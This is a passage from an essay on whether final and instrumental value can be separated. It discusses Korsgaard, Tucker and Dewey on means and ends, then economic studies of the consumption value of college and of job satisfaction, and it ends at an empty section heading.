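A better reply, at least for the coat and the pan, uses Jonathan Dancy's distinction, mentioned by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, between the features that make a thing good and the circumstances that allow those features to do so. Tucker counts anything that helps to explain a thing's value as a source of that value. But a match lights because someone strikes it, though it would not light without oxygen. In the same way, the pan's beauty may be what makes it worth having for its own sake, and its usefulness may be what allows the beauty to count for so much. Tucker's point about the knife does not affect this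 reply, because cutting well is what makes a knife good. The reply does not help Kagan, who says that the pen's final value is due to its instrumental role and so can't treat that role as a background condition. Tucker calls the pen the most powerful of the examples, but it seems more exposed to his objection than the frying pan.

If the pan is good because it is beautiful, some philosophers would call its value intrinsic after all, though conditional. *Value Theory* (2014) describes a strict use of "intrinsic", which excludes value that depends on a thing's relations, and a looser use, which allows it. It also points out that any claim we can make with one use can be made with the other, so the choice between them doesn't change the cook's £90 loss.

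Tucker also objects that conditionalists treat "valued" and "valuable" as synonyms. People love and hate the same things, so if valuing a thing made it finally good, some things would be both finally good and finally bad. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also report the complaint that Korsgaard does not clearly separate being valued from being valuable in her 1983 paper. She is clearer in her 1986 paper, where she says that people sometimes want what is not good.

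Tucker thinks the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, because they stir the feelings of particular people, whereas he takes final value to be impartial. Korsgaard need not accept that assumption, and in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025) she argues for the priority of what is good for someone. Impartial value also matters less when classifying one person's goals, since we want to know what the geology course is worth to the bookkeeper. Tucker's view doesn't support a scheme that sorts everything into means and ends either, because he says sentimental value is neither final nor instrumental, which makes it another kind of value that the scheme leaves out.

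In his later paper, *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker argues that intrinsic value remains the basic concept in the theory of value. If final value means value that is not instrumental, he says, it includes too many unrelated things, such as being a good tennis player. If it means value as an end, only states of affairs can have it, because only they can be goals. A person can aim to own a coat or to listen to a friend, but she can't aim at a coat or a friend. If it means value that doesn't derive from anything else's value, he is willing to grant that objects have it, but he thinks the value of states of affairs matters more. Lives, outcomes and whole worlds are made up of states of affairs, and we can define a thing's instrumental value by the intrinsic value of what it causes or prevents.

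Tucker deals with conditional ends by including the condition in the state that has value. Suppose Linus and Sally's friendship is good as an end only if it makes them happy. Tucker prefers to say that their happy friendship has unconditional value, rather than that their friendship has conditional value. Counting both values would count the same good twice.

Tucker's proposal would not let us separate a mixed goal into its final and instrumental value, though it is a fair warning against double counting. On this approach, the cook's end is to own a beautiful pan that fries well. The frying is part of what has final value, so we can't remove the pan's usefulness and expect the rest to stay the same. Whether we say the pan has conditional value or the larger state has unconditional value, we have to know how well the pan works before we can say what it is worth as an end.

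### For its own sake, and for hers

The phrase "for its own sake" can also mislead. Chappell (2009), in *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness*, gives the example of a memento, which we may value because it connects us with someone we care about. We value that connection in its own right, so the memento is not a means. But we don't keep it for the memento's benefit, as we might look after a child for the child's benefit. Chappell therefore distinguishes having final value from being of ultimate concern. A thing is of ultimate concern if we have reason to act on its behalf.

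Langton gives a similar case in which a man values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He doesn't value the ring for its effects, so it isn't a means for him, but he doesn't value it purely for itself either. She concludes that Korsgaard's division between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means doesn't cover every way of valuing a thing.

These cases show that Korsgaard's categories need some refinement, but also that a tempting argument for calling everything except people a means fails. The bookkeeper studies geology for her own sake, in the sense that she is trying to improve her own life, but geology need not be only a means to improving it. Her fieldwork can have final value even though she is the one who matters.

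On Korsgaard's view, valuing something as a means still differs from valuing it as an end. The cook can tell whether she is thinking about how evenly the pan heats or about the color of the enamel. But she can't use the distinction to classify the pan itself as only a means or only an end, because she values it in both ways. The bookkeeper has the same difficulty with her course. A defender of the split could list the two ways of valuing separately and add up the amounts, as in the bundle reply. This may be accurate enough for some goals. But for conditional ends like the pan, the amounts hold only in the circumstances in which they were measured, and a change in a thing's usefulness can change what it is worth for its own sake. Korsgaard can accept all this and still allow for things that are good whatever their circumstances, a category that Dewey did not think we needed.

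## Dewey on the continuum of means and ends

Korsgaard thinks that when we justify one thing by another, we must eventually reach something unconditionally good. For Dewey, we only have to reach something that nobody is questioning at the moment, though we may question it later. He therefore saw no need for intrinsic value in Korsgaard's sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that value judgments have no point outside the situations in which people make them.

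Dewey rejected the belief that means and ends are two kinds of thing. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he calls them "two ways of regarding the same actuality". This does not mean he thought people want everything for the sake of something else. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, notes that some readers find no notion of intrinsic value in Dewey, but argues that he refined the idea rather than giving it up.

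### Prizing, appraising and ends-in-view

Dewey distinguished two activities that people call valuing. To prize something is to like it or hold it dear, which for him includes a tendency to go after it or take care of it. To appraise something is to judge whether it is worth having, given what it takes to get and what it leads to. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman eats ice cream out of habit, so she prizes it. She then discovers that she can't digest lactose and that the ice cream is giving her stomach aches. She appraises it when she considers whether to give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. Dewey says in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that valuation takes place "only when there is something the matter" (quoted in Eames, 1961, *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*).

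If the woman settles on lactose-free ice cream, it becomes her end-in-view. An end-in-view is an aim that guides what a person does and that she can revise as she learns about the means. She might drop hers if the ice cream tasted chalky.

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey argues that an end-in-view is strictly a means in present action. People threw things and shot arrows before they had anything to aim at, he says. They liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make their shooting more effective and interesting. The target helps the archer direct the shot she is taking now. A sailor steers by the stars without sailing toward them, and the thought of the harbor helps him steer in the same way.

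The thought of the harbor is a means because it helps the sailor get there, but this doesn't show that the harbor itself is a means to anything. Critics have accused Dewey of confusing a goal with the plan for achieving it, and the criticism is partly justified here. He is more careful in *Experience and Nature* (1925), where he distinguishes ends-in-view from endings, which can occur without anyone aiming at them. Hauptli (2014) quotes him in *Lecture Supplement on Dewey's Experience and Nature* as saying that an ending can be a moment of ecstasy, a matter of fact or a tragedy.

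Dewey's case against treating means and ends as two kinds of thing depends on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that every end we reach is also a cause of what follows. The second is that we cannot determine an end's worth before we know what its means require us to give up. The third is that appraising a thing as a means changes how we prize it as an end. Someone who wants to measure final and instrumental value separately can accept the first claim and most of the second, but the third is a serious problem for them.

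### Every end is also a cause

When the sailor reaches the harbor, he still has a cargo to unload and perhaps another voyage to plan, so his arrival begins one activity as it ends another. Dewey thinks everyone knows this in practice and forgets it only because of theories of ends. He also denies that the early part of a process exists merely for the sake of the last part. In a passage Hauptli quotes, he says that a musical phrase has a close, but that the earlier notes are not there only to get us to it. Similarly, the bookkeeper's graduation will start her search for a job, and her years on the course will have been more than a way to reach graduation day.

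Dewey's claim that ends have consequences of their own is true, but it establishes less than he wanted. A man's last holiday with his father may leave him with photographs and a credit card bill, though he didn't go for either. Even when a person wants the effects of an end, she can add their value to the value of the end itself, as the bookkeeper did with her job prospects and her enjoyment. The claim does count against the idea that reaching an end uses up means and leaves nothing behind, but it gives us no reason to think that final and instrumental value depend on each other.

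Critics also object that the relation between means and ends is not symmetrical. The voyage brought the sailor to the harbor, but the harbor did not cause the voyage. The harbor may be a means to his next voyage, but that only makes it one step in a one-way series. This objection limits what the consequence claim can show. If means and ends depend on each other, it must be in some way other than causing each other, and Dewey's best candidate is their effect on each other in deliberation.

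### The walker at the ditch

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example based on Dewey's *How We Think* to illustrate the claim that what it takes to reach an end can change how much we value it. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She considers jumping it, then looks for a log to use as a bridge. The only log that will reach is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her badly. She begins to think the lake isn't so attractive. She also notices a hungry-looking bear on the other side, which would give her a reason to stay where she is even if the log were perfectly safe.

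Dewey thinks she has to consider both the log, a drawback of crossing, and the bear, a consequence of having crossed, before she can judge whether her end is worth pursuing. Reaching the lake was only a provisional end, though she set out as if it were settled.

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey makes the same point about the maxim that the end justifies the means. He agrees that only results can justify means, but he objects to speaking of *the* end, because every act has many results. Even if a lie saved a man's soul, it would still have the usual effects of lying on people's trust. A person who looks only at the result she likes makes the same mistake as someone who holds a finger close to her eye and concludes it is larger than the mountain behind it.

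Dewey sometimes goes further and says that without means we don't have an end at all, only a wish. People enjoyed the thought of flying long before they could aim to fly. Flying became an aim once they had studied how a bird stays up despite being heavier than air. The bookkeeper may have dreamed for years of working with rocks, but by Dewey's account she had no end-in-view until she knew of a course she could get into and pay for.

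All this is good advice about choosing, but it doesn't show that the value of the lake depends on the ditch. Suppose a day at the lake is worth 10 units to the walker and the risk of crossing on the log counts 14 units against going, so she stays on her side. When a neighbor brings a wide plank, the risk counts only 1 unit against going, and she crosses. We can explain both decisions by subtracting the risk from a value that stayed at 10. The bookkeeper's choice worked the same way when the university halved her costs and her enjoyment stayed the same.

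Dewey might reply that the walker prized the lake less when she saw the log. The encyclopedia says that we prize something less when getting it proves too demanding, and explains this as a weaker tendency to pursue it. But if prizing is only a tendency to pursue, then anyone who turns back prizes her goal less by definition. That definition makes the cost claim look like the feedback claim. It also repeats the fault of the no-results test, which confuses how much a person likes something with whether she will do what it takes to get it. The walker's reaction to the plank suggests that she liked the lake as much as ever.

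The same problem affects a measure of value that McDonald quotes from Dewey. Dewey says we should judge how much a person values an end by the care she devotes to its means, not by what she says about it. This helps identify people who claim to love geology but never open a book on it. However, the care a person devotes also depends on how much the means require. Someone who can walk to the lake across a flat field takes no trouble to get there, but may love the lake more than the woman who spends an hour testing logs.

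### The buyer of the suit

The encyclopedia's example for the feedback claim, also based on Dewey, is a man buying a suit. He normally cares more about durability and a low price than about style, but he needs this suit for interviews that could get him a much better-paid job. He might give style more weight to impress the interviewers. He might expect to care more about style once he can afford it, and choose a suit that he will still like then. Or he might expect to wear the suit only to get the job, and decide that it needn't last.

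Dewey argues that people often don't know how much a quality matters to them until they see it combined with others and consider what they need the thing for. If the man already had fixed priorities and simply added them up, he would hardly need to deliberate, because he could look at the suits and let his existing preferences decide. This argument is plausible, and it means that a record of the man's past purchases would be a poor guide to what he should buy now.

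It does not yet show that his deliberation changed what he values for its own sake. Suppose he would usually pay £30 extra for a stylish cut, but for the interviews he pays £200 extra. If he goes back to paying £30 once he has the job and no longer needs to impress anyone, the other £170 reflected the cut's instrumental value. If he instead pays £90, and his higher salary doesn't explain the difference, then choosing a suit for the interviews seems to have changed his taste.

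Only the man who ends up paying £90 illustrates the feedback claim. Wanting to impress an interviewer doesn't require a change in taste. Expecting to care more about style after a pay rise does involve a change, but the money may cause it rather than the appraisal. The suit example therefore illustrates how feedback could happen, but it isn't evidence that feedback occurs.

Dewey's account of taste gives him a better argument. A novice and a connoisseur may like the same wine, but the connoisseur knows which features she likes and has tried enough wines to trust her liking. Appraising things makes us notice more about them, and what we notice can change what we enjoy. A man who spends an afternoon comparing lapels to impress an employer may start to notice lapels wherever he goes. The bookkeeper might learn to identify minerals for the exam and then enjoy walking on a stony beach more than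 she used to.

If this happens, we can't find the final value of her course by imagining it without its uses and asking how much she would still enjoy it, because without the exam she would not have learned to enjoy so much of it. The cook's enameled pan raised a similar problem, but the pan was worth less to her as soon as its base warped. Dewey is describing a change that takes time and may outlast its cause. The man, for example, could go on liking a good cut after he retires.

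Critics object that we don't always prize a means as much as its end. They are right. A patient can judge a root canal to be an excellent means of saving a tooth without coming to prize the procedure itself. The feedback claim is therefore false as a general law, though it may still be true of many goals that people pursue for years.

### Means that become part of their result

Dewey also distinguished means that are external to their result from means that become part of it. Builders take down the scaffolding when a house is finished, but the bricks remain part of the house. A melody's notes are both the means of producing it and what it consists of.

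Dewey used this distinction to criticize the way people work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Early Aesthetics*, he says in *Experience and Nature* that much labor has no meaning the worker can enjoy, and that we call it useful although it damages human well-being. He thought equally little of arts that are only final, which he considered mere amusements. In good art, means and ends interpenetrate, in a well-made pot as much as in a painting. He therefore cared more about the difference between good and bad art than the one between useful and fine art.

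The golfer's putt is a means of this kind, since it is part of the golf. But becoming part of a result is not enough to make something an end. The encyclopedia article *Value and Valuation* gives the example of a stick of wood used to make a violin. The wood stays in the violin, but the maker would accept an equally good piece instead, whereas a violinist who loves a sonata would not accept other music in its place. So whether a means remains in the result matters less than whether something else could replace it without loss, which is the question behind the substitute test.

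Some means also stay external to their ends, as Dewey's critics point out, and this is often not a fault. A good anesthetic is no worse because it plays no part in the healthy life that follows an operation. This objection does not affect the cost claim, since we still have to count the costs of an external means. It does limit the feedback claim, because people have little reason to become attached to a means they deal with only briefly.

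### Arithmetic and poetry

In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey uses arithmetic to show how the two kinds of value affect each other. He argues that arithmetic, like poetry, should at some time and place be something a pupil simply enjoys. If she never enjoys it for itself, it will be less useful to her later, because she will miss some of what it can do for her other ends.

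This reverses the direction of the feedback claim. Arithmetic becomes more useful to the pupil because she has liked it, whereas the man buying a suit came to like style because it was useful. Dewey says little about how this works. Presumably a pupil who has enjoyed playing with numbers is quicker to notice when a number would help her, such as when planning a garden or checking a bill. Someone who learned the same rules by drill might pass the same test but never think to use them.

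If Dewey is right about this, we could misjudge how useful a subject is by ignoring the pupil's enjoyment of it. But he asserts the claim without testing it, and it could be true of arithmetic but not of first aid. The claim is also compatible with teaching a subject for its uses. Dewey says teachers should show a pupil the use of arithmetic by letting her find that she needs it for something she already wants to do, instead of lecturing her about the distant future.

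Dewey resists ranking school subjects by their value because what a subject is good for depends on the situation. Science can help an army, a business or a hospital, and none of these is its real purpose. He identifies education with living a fruitful and meaningful life, not with a means to living, and calls school subjects ingredients of that life. If pupils are absorbed in Latin, that is enough to show that it has value, and their teacher need not name a future use for it. Since time is limited, the most anyone can ask is whether another subject is both worthwhile in itself and more useful.

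That last concession is close to the bundle reply, because it treats usefulness as something extra that can decide between two subjects worth studying for themselves. It fits badly with Dewey's point about arithmetic, because if enjoying a subject affects its usefulness, a school can't hold the enjoyment fixed while comparing the uses.

The chapter also contains a more radical argument against measuring final value. Dewey imagines a man who enjoys talking to his friends, hearing a symphony, eating his meals, reading a book and earning money, each at a different time. While he is enjoying one of them, it is good in its own way and no substitute would do. He has no reason to compare them until they conflict and he has to give one up. He then considers what each would contribute to his situation, which for Dewey means treating them as means. If he is starving, he will choose the meal, and if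 he is well fed and rarely hears music, he will probably choose the symphony.

On this account, the £60,000 that the bookkeeper put on her enjoyment of geology could not measure how much she prizes it. To name a price, she would have to compare the fieldwork with everything else the money could buy, and she would already have stopped regarding it as an end. This seems to go too far, because having to choose between two ends doesn't turn them into means. A man who can't both hear the symphony and have dinner with his friends may just want the dinner more, without asking what further end either would serve.

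### Where deliberation stops

The standard objection to Dewey is that his appraisals only concern means. To appraise something, we consider whether we would value its consequences. But then we can ask what makes those consequences valuable, and the questions will never end unless something is good for its own sake.

Dewey used this argument himself in 1916. He said that we can't stop asking what a useful thing is good for unless we reach something good for itself, and that some goods "are not good for anything; they are just goods". He thought deliberation stops at something a person holds dear and isn't appraising on that occasion. At the ditch, the walker takes it for granted that she doesn't want to break a leg. She may question her caution another day, if she notices that it is keeping her indoors. So every deliberation stops somewhere, but they need not all stop at the same thing.

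The objection is most serious when we combine the consequence claim with the cost claim. If every end has further effects, and the walker must know them all before she can say what the lake is worth, she will never finish deliberating. Dewey can avoid this by weakening the cost claim, so that the walker needs to know only enough to resolve her present difficulty. The objection doesn't affect the feedback claim, which is about how people's likings change, not where justification ends.

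Something a person isn't questioning may still be a poor place to stop. A bully, for example, might never question his enjoyment of other people's fear. Richardson, whose reading of Aristotle placed some ends in a middle rank, gives a fuller account of how we can reason about final ends. He thinks that many of them are vague, and that we can reason about them by making them more specific and then judging how well the more specific end fits with our other ends and beliefs. The bookkeeper might start with the vague aim of spending her life among rocks and decide that for her this means survey work within an hour's drive of her mother. She has reasoned about what she wants for its own sake without treating it as a means to something else.

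Richardson thus agrees with Dewey that we can revise our ends as we learn more, but he thinks Dewey was too reluctant to give ultimate ends any role. His account bears mainly on the cost claim. On his account, learning about means can still give us reason to change our ends, but we can revise an end without appraising it as a means. An ultimate end can also guide the bookkeeper's choices without being a quantity she tries to maximize.

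### Goal, attitude or moment

Dewey's critics conclude that his arguments don't eliminate the distinction between instrumental and final value. They are right, and Dewey himself needs the distinction. His feedback claim is that appraising something as a means changes how we prize it as an end, which would make no sense if the two were the same. The critics' objection applies to a conclusion some people draw from his three claims, not to the claims themselves. We can keep the distinction and still deny that it sorts goals into two groups.

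Dewey and Korsgaard both think that whether something is a means or an end depends on how a person regards it. For Korsgaard, this lets the cook's pan be both at once, since she can admire its enamel while relying on its even heat. For Dewey, the answer also depends on what she is doing at the time. On the account in the 1916 passages, the pan is an end while she enjoys using it and becomes a means when she has to decide whether to sell it.

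Dewey's answer helps explain why the bookkeeper's afternoon on the cliff feels so different from the evening she spends filling in loan forms, although both belong to the same course. It also suggests that we might keep the instrumental–consummatory split by sorting moments instead of goals, so that the afternoon counts as enjoying an end and the evening as gathering means.

But some of Dewey's other examples count against this. In *Experience and Nature*, as Hauptli quotes him, he calls communication both instrumental and consummatory, because it gets us other people's help and we enjoy it for its own sake. Both can be true of one conversation. It is also unclear when enjoying something turns into appraising it. Eames points out that Dewey sometimes describes a shock or a felt difficulty, but elsewhere says that enjoyment passes "insensibly" into appraisal. Late in life, Dewey admitted that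 he had separated the two too sharply, and called the difference one of "phase in development". If one phase gradually becomes the other, many moments will be as hard to classify as the goals were.

Korsgaard seems to be right that something is an end for a person because she values it as one. Dewey adds that her attitude can change as she acts, and that her reasons for acting can change it. The two views are compatible, although Dewey would not accept Korsgaard's further claim that there is an unconditional good. His addition matters for anyone who studies motives by asking people why they do things, as psychologists do with students. The bookkeeper would probably give one answer on the cliff and another while filling in the loan forms, and both could be true when she gave them.

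## Education and work: can the two kinds of value be separated?

The bookkeeper's sum, £60,000 for her enjoyment of the geology course plus £70,000 for the jobs it would open to her, assumes that neither amount depends on the other. A fuller version would be:

total value = final part + instrumental part + interaction

The final part is what the course would be worth to her if she enjoyed it but it led to nothing further. The instrumental part is what it would be worth if she got no pleasure from it and took it only for what it leads to. The interaction is the total minus both parts, so the formula holds whatever the numbers are. Separability is the further claim that the interaction is zero.

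The interaction is probably close to zero for the cyclist who enjoys her ride and saves the bus fare. It is large for the cook's enameled pan, because beauty and usefulness were worth £60 more to her together than apart. The geology course may be like the pan. Suppose the bookkeeper would do less well in the course if she didn't care for geology, and the jobs open to her would then be worth £45,000 instead of £70,000.

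| | Enameled pan | Geology course |
|---|---|---|
| **Total value** | £100 | £130,000 |
| **Final part** (enjoyed but useless) | £10 | £60,000 |
| **Instrumental part** (useful but not enjoyed) | £30 | £45,000 |
| **Interaction** | £60 | £25,000 |

The interaction belongs to neither part, which makes it easy to miscount. If we take away the bookkeeper's enjoyment, she loses £85,000, because some of her job prospects go with it. Taking away the jobs instead loses her £70,000. These losses add up to £155,000, which is £25,000 more than the whole course is worth, because we have counted the interaction twice. If we measure each part alone, we get £105,000 and miss the interaction.

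An interaction can also be negative. A woman might get £20 worth of pleasure from a Sunday's baking, and she could make £50 by selling cakes even if she disliked baking. But if baking for customers spoils some of the fun, the Sunday may be worth only £55 to her, £15 less than the two values added together.

To find the interaction, then, a researcher needs to know the total and both parts. Economists have studied the value of schooling for decades but have mostly tried to measure one part at a time.

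### Schooling as consumption and investment

Economists usually treat education as an investment, but many also accept that college benefits students while they are there, which they call its consumption value. This is only a rough guide to final value, because it mainly separates present benefits from later ones. *The Consumption Value of College* (Gong, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) includes free transport on campus, though few students ride a bus for its own sake. *College as Country Club* (Jacob, McCall and Stange, 2015) excludes benefits that arrive after college, so the pleasure a graduate takes in looking at cliffs when she is fifty would not count.

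Another common term, "non-pecuniary", doesn't mean "final" either. *How large are returns to schooling?* compares Norwegian siblings and finds that those with an extra year of schooling earn about 5.2% more and are less likely to divorce or need disability payments. A lasting marriage and good health are not wages, but they are results of schooling, so they are part of its instrumental value.

An early way to estimate consumption value was to compare how much schooling people get with how much would maximize their wealth. Lazear (1977), in *Education*, used data on young men to ask whether schooling raises incomes or whether richer people simply buy more of it. He treated education as a joint product, which raises potential wages and also brings pleasure or displeasure. He found that schooling does raise incomes, and that going from no schooling to twelve years roughly triples the average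 person's wealth. But people left school before reaching the amount that would have maximized their wealth. Lazear concluded that education is a "bad", in the economist's sense of something people would pay to avoid, and that they leave early because they dislike attending school.

If another year at school would add £20,000 to a boy's lifetime wealth and he leaves anyway, he seems to dislike the prospect of that year by at least £20,000. We can infer this only about the year he refused, because he may have loved school until he was fifteen and been tired of it at sixteen. He may also have left because nobody would lend him the money to stay, or because he didn't know how much the extra year would add.

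The same reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion. *How large are returns to schooling?* cites researchers who found that some subjects and graduate programs bring low or negative financial returns and inferred that students choose them partly as consumption. Jacob and colleagues object that this method can't separate the pleasure of studying from a preference for the work that follows. The bookkeeper might accept a geologist's low salary because she wants to work outdoors. If we looked only at her wages, we would credit the course with value that comes from the job.

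Their objection also affects how we use the formula. Part of the course's instrumental value is that it leads to work she would do partly for its own sake. The end that a means serves can itself be a mixed goal, so even a perfect measure of the course's instrumental value would not be a measure of money.

### What students pay for

Jacob and colleagues instead studied which colleges students choose. They combined national samples of the high school classes of 1992 and 2004 with data on 1,235 four-year colleges, and estimated how strongly price, distance, academic spending and amenities attracted students. By "amenities" they meant spending on student services and on things like dormitories, dining and sport. In 2007, American four-year colleges spent an average of 51 cents on these for every dollar spent on academics, but some spent far more than others. The researchers could allow for lasting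 attractions that their data didn't record, such as a beautiful setting, because the same colleges appeared in both years.

They estimate that students would pay about 0.14% more to attend a college that spends 1% more on amenities. On average, students would pay nothing extra for higher spending on teaching, though high-achieving students would. Richer students would pay the most for amenities.

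This is good evidence that students want more from college than a higher salary. But the study sorts college spending, which doesn't divide neatly into means and ends. The bookkeeper's afternoon on the cliff would count as academic spending, although she loved it, and the financial aid office would count as an amenity. High-achieving students who pay more for good teaching may love learning or may expect it to help their careers. Jacob and colleagues recognize part of the problem, noting that spending on student services goes with higher graduation rates and that one feature of a college may be both consumption and investment.

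During the pandemic, economists could try something close to the substitute test, with online teaching as the substitute. Aucejo, French and Zafar (2021), in *Estimating Students’ Valuation for College Experiences*, surveyed about 1,500 Arizona State University undergraduates in April 2020, when classes had moved online and campus activities had stopped. Students estimated how likely they were to enrol at various prices in each of six possible autumns, which differed in whether teaching was in person, whether campus social life had resumed and whether the virus was under control. If a student is as likely to enrol with social life at $13,000 as without it at $12,000, social life is worth about $1,000 to her.

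On average, students would pay 4.2% of their yearly net cost for in-person teaching and 8.1% for campus social life, or roughly $540 and $1,050 at the average net cost of $12,948. How much they valued in-person teaching varied widely. A tenth of students would have needed at least $1,704 a year to accept it instead of online teaching, while another tenth would have paid at least $2,726 a year to get it. Students whose parents had not been to college would pay about half as much for social life as other students, but Aucejo and colleagues attribute most of this gap to constraints on their time and money. A student who works more than twenty hours a week may be willing to pay little for social life because she has no free evenings, even if she enjoys it as much as other students do.

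The survey comes closer than the earlier methods to isolating what students enjoy, but it shares a weakness with the substitute test, since an online course may not have the same effects as a classroom one. A student might pay for a classroom because she thinks she will learn more there. Aucejo and colleagues say that both amenities may bring future benefits, such as contacts who help with finding work, and that students who value social life more also expect to earn more at thirty-five. The $1,050 may therefore include final value, instrumental value and interaction, in proportions that we can't determine from the survey.

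### The missing purchases

Gong and colleagues tried to measure everything that college provides in place of things students would otherwise buy. They start from American survey data, in which people's spending nearly doubles around the time they leave college but changes much less during college or in the years just after. People usually prefer a steady standard of living to a few poor years followed by richer ones. If students could borrow against their future wages and choose not to, perhaps they already live better than their spending suggests, because they get so much free on campus. Their example is playing frisbee with friends on the lawn.

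The economics behind this is a rule for spreading consumption over time. Someone who can borrow freely should arrange her spending so that an extra dollar would do her as much good now as she expects it to do later. If we leave out interest and impatience, which roughly cancel in the main estimates, the rule is:

U′(S + V) = E[U′(C)]

Here S is what a student spends in college, V is the consumption value of college, and C is what she will spend afterwards. U′ is the benefit of one more dollar, which falls as she gets richer, and E is the average over the futures she thinks possible. If we know everything else, we can solve for V.

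Suppose a student lives on $8,000 a year and thinks she is equally likely to spend $16,000 or $40,000 a year after college. The average is $28,000, but an extra dollar would matter much more to her in the poorer future. Under a standard assumption about how much people dislike risk, she should behave as if she were sure of about $21,000. If she doesn't want to borrow more, college must be providing the $13,000 difference between that and what she lives on now.

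The data come from students who entered Berea College, in Kentucky, in 2001. Berea takes students mostly from poorer families, charges them no tuition and gives them all campus jobs. The survey asked how much they spent, what they expected to earn, how they felt about risk and whether they would take a further loan at a reasonable rate. Of the 300 students in the main sample, 240 said they would not take the loan. Half of them gave reasons that suggested they disliked debt, but leaving these students out barely changed the results.

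Gong and colleagues put the average consumption value of the first year at about $14,300. The estimate falls to between $4,300 and $5,200 when the calculation assumes that students forecast their futures accurately, mostly because entering students were far too optimistic about their earnings. If a student expects to be rich and still spends little, it takes a large consumption value to explain why she doesn't want to spend more.

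Using the students' own forecasts makes sense, since people can only plan with the beliefs they have, but it works only if they planned with the beliefs they reported. If a student says in a survey that she will earn a high income but budgets as though she might not, her caution will look like a large benefit from college. The true figure could then be well below $14,300. Estimates under most of the alternative assumptions that Gong and colleagues tried were between $12,000 and $14,400, and a fuller model of lifetime spending gave $22,600.

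The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. The first version gave up to $11,600 a year, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Education fact of the day* (2019), and an intermediate version of *The Consumption Value of College* gave up to $15,110. All the estimates suggest that students benefit substantially from college while they are there. About 80% of the students at Berea also said they enjoyed college more than they would enjoy being out of it.

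This need not mean that they enjoyed studying. *How large are returns to schooling?* suggests that most people, apart from the more intellectually curious, would rather be doing something else than studying or sitting in class, and that the pleasures of college lie in sport, friends and living away from parents. In the main estimates from Berea, men got more consumption value than women, and Gong and colleagues point out that they also spent less time studying. (The difference between men and women reverses when the calculation assumes accurate forecasts, so we shouldn't put much weight on it.)

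The method is also likely to miss the kind of enjoyment that matters most for a mixed goal, because it counts a benefit only if it replaces something students would otherwise pay for. Gong and colleagues give pride in attending college as an example of what it leaves out. The bookkeeper's delight in understanding a fold would be another, unless it replaced a purchase such as a weekend away. So their figure could overestimate what college provides in place of purchases and still omit much of the value of learning for its own sake.

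### Whether enjoyment changes what schooling brings

Gong and colleagues then add their estimate of the consumption value to the financial return, as in the bookkeeper's sum but on a larger scale. After discounting for the delay, the students expected to earn an average of $825,000 over their lives with college and $542,000 without it, a gain of about 52%. Four years of consumption value add another 9.7 percentage points, which raises the total return by almost a fifth.

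The sum is a fair account of what these students expected to get, but it doesn't show what the $825,000 would have been if they had hated college. Nearly half of the students who entered Berea dropped out, and miserable students are presumably more likely to leave. If a bored student has a two-thirds chance of finishing a course, job prospects worth £70,000 to a graduate are worth about £47,000 to her when she enrols, assuming she gets nothing for leaving early. The £23,000 difference would be an interaction between enjoying the course and getting a job from it.

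Aucejo and colleagues have some evidence for this. They compared students' survey answers with their enrolment the following autumn, when the university was closest to the scenario with remote classes and little social life. Students who had put a high value on both amenities were 4 percentage points less likely to enrol than those who had put a low value on both, and the gap was nearly 6 points after adjusting for their backgrounds. The students who cared most about enjoying college were therefore less likely to continue toward the degree when college became less enjoyable.

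This is weak evidence for a positive interaction. Some of these students may only have postponed their studies for a year, and some may have left because they thought online teaching would do less for their careers. The gap is also small, so the two parts might be nearly separate for most students. Still, there is a plausible way here that taking away the enjoyment could also take away some of the earnings.

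Gong and colleagues calculate each student's consumption value partly from her expected earnings, so a correlation between the two in the Berea data can't show whether enjoyment and earnings interact. If two students spend the same amount and feel the same about risk, the one who expects higher pay will usually have the higher consumption value. Students with better high school grades, for example, have higher consumption values, which could mean that they enjoy college more or that they expect to earn more. Testing for an interaction would require a measure of enjoyment that isn't calculated from expected earnings.

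Another difficulty is that schooling may change what people want, much as Dewey thought that appraising something can change how we prize it. *How large are returns to schooling?* examines American survey data in which more than half of high school dropouts agree that a person has to live pretty much for today, compared with less than 30% of college graduates from similar families. Perhaps patient people stay in school longer, but if school also makes people patient, the price a student puts on her education will depend on when we ask her. The bookkeeper might value the fieldwork at £60,000 at thirty-four and £120,000 at thirty-seven, and it isn't obvious which figure belongs in the formula.

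### Taking away the results of work

Work raises the same problem, because people's reported job satisfaction is weak evidence of how much they value the work itself. The economists Oreopoulos and Salvanes, cited in Econlib (2011), found that high school dropouts are 7 percentage points less likely than college graduates to be satisfied with their jobs. The effect may be tiny, as the blog post says, but a worker can be satisfied because the work is absorbing or because it pays the rent and ends at five. Graduates may also expect more from their jobs, and so report the same satisfaction with better ones.

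Experimenters can do better with small tasks, because they can change what the work leads to without changing the work itself. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) had people build Lego figures, which were either kept or taken apart. This comes close to the no-results test. If someone builds less when her figures are taken apart, she cares what becomes of them. She might enjoy building as much as ever but have lost a further result she wanted. Or the building itself might have become dull because it led nowhere, and only this would be an interaction. It would help to compare people who love Lego with people who are indifferent to it. If taking the figures apart discourages the enthusiasts far more than the others, their pleasure in building probably depends on making something that lasts.

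Lottery winners, whose working lives Cesarini and colleagues (2017) studied, are in a similar position to the bookkeeper in the stopping test. A prize replaces some of their wages, and they can then decide whether to keep working. A winner who stays in her job may still need the wages if the prize was modest. If she doesn't need them, she has some other reason to stay, but it may be the company, the status or a fear of empty afternoons. A winner who leaves may have loved her job but wanted more time with her grandchildren. If a winner gives up only her Fridays, we learn roughly how much she valued the fifth day of work, but very little about the other four. Similarly, a teacher who would refuse to work a sixth day for any amount of money might still be horrified to give up teaching altogether.

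### Adding a reward

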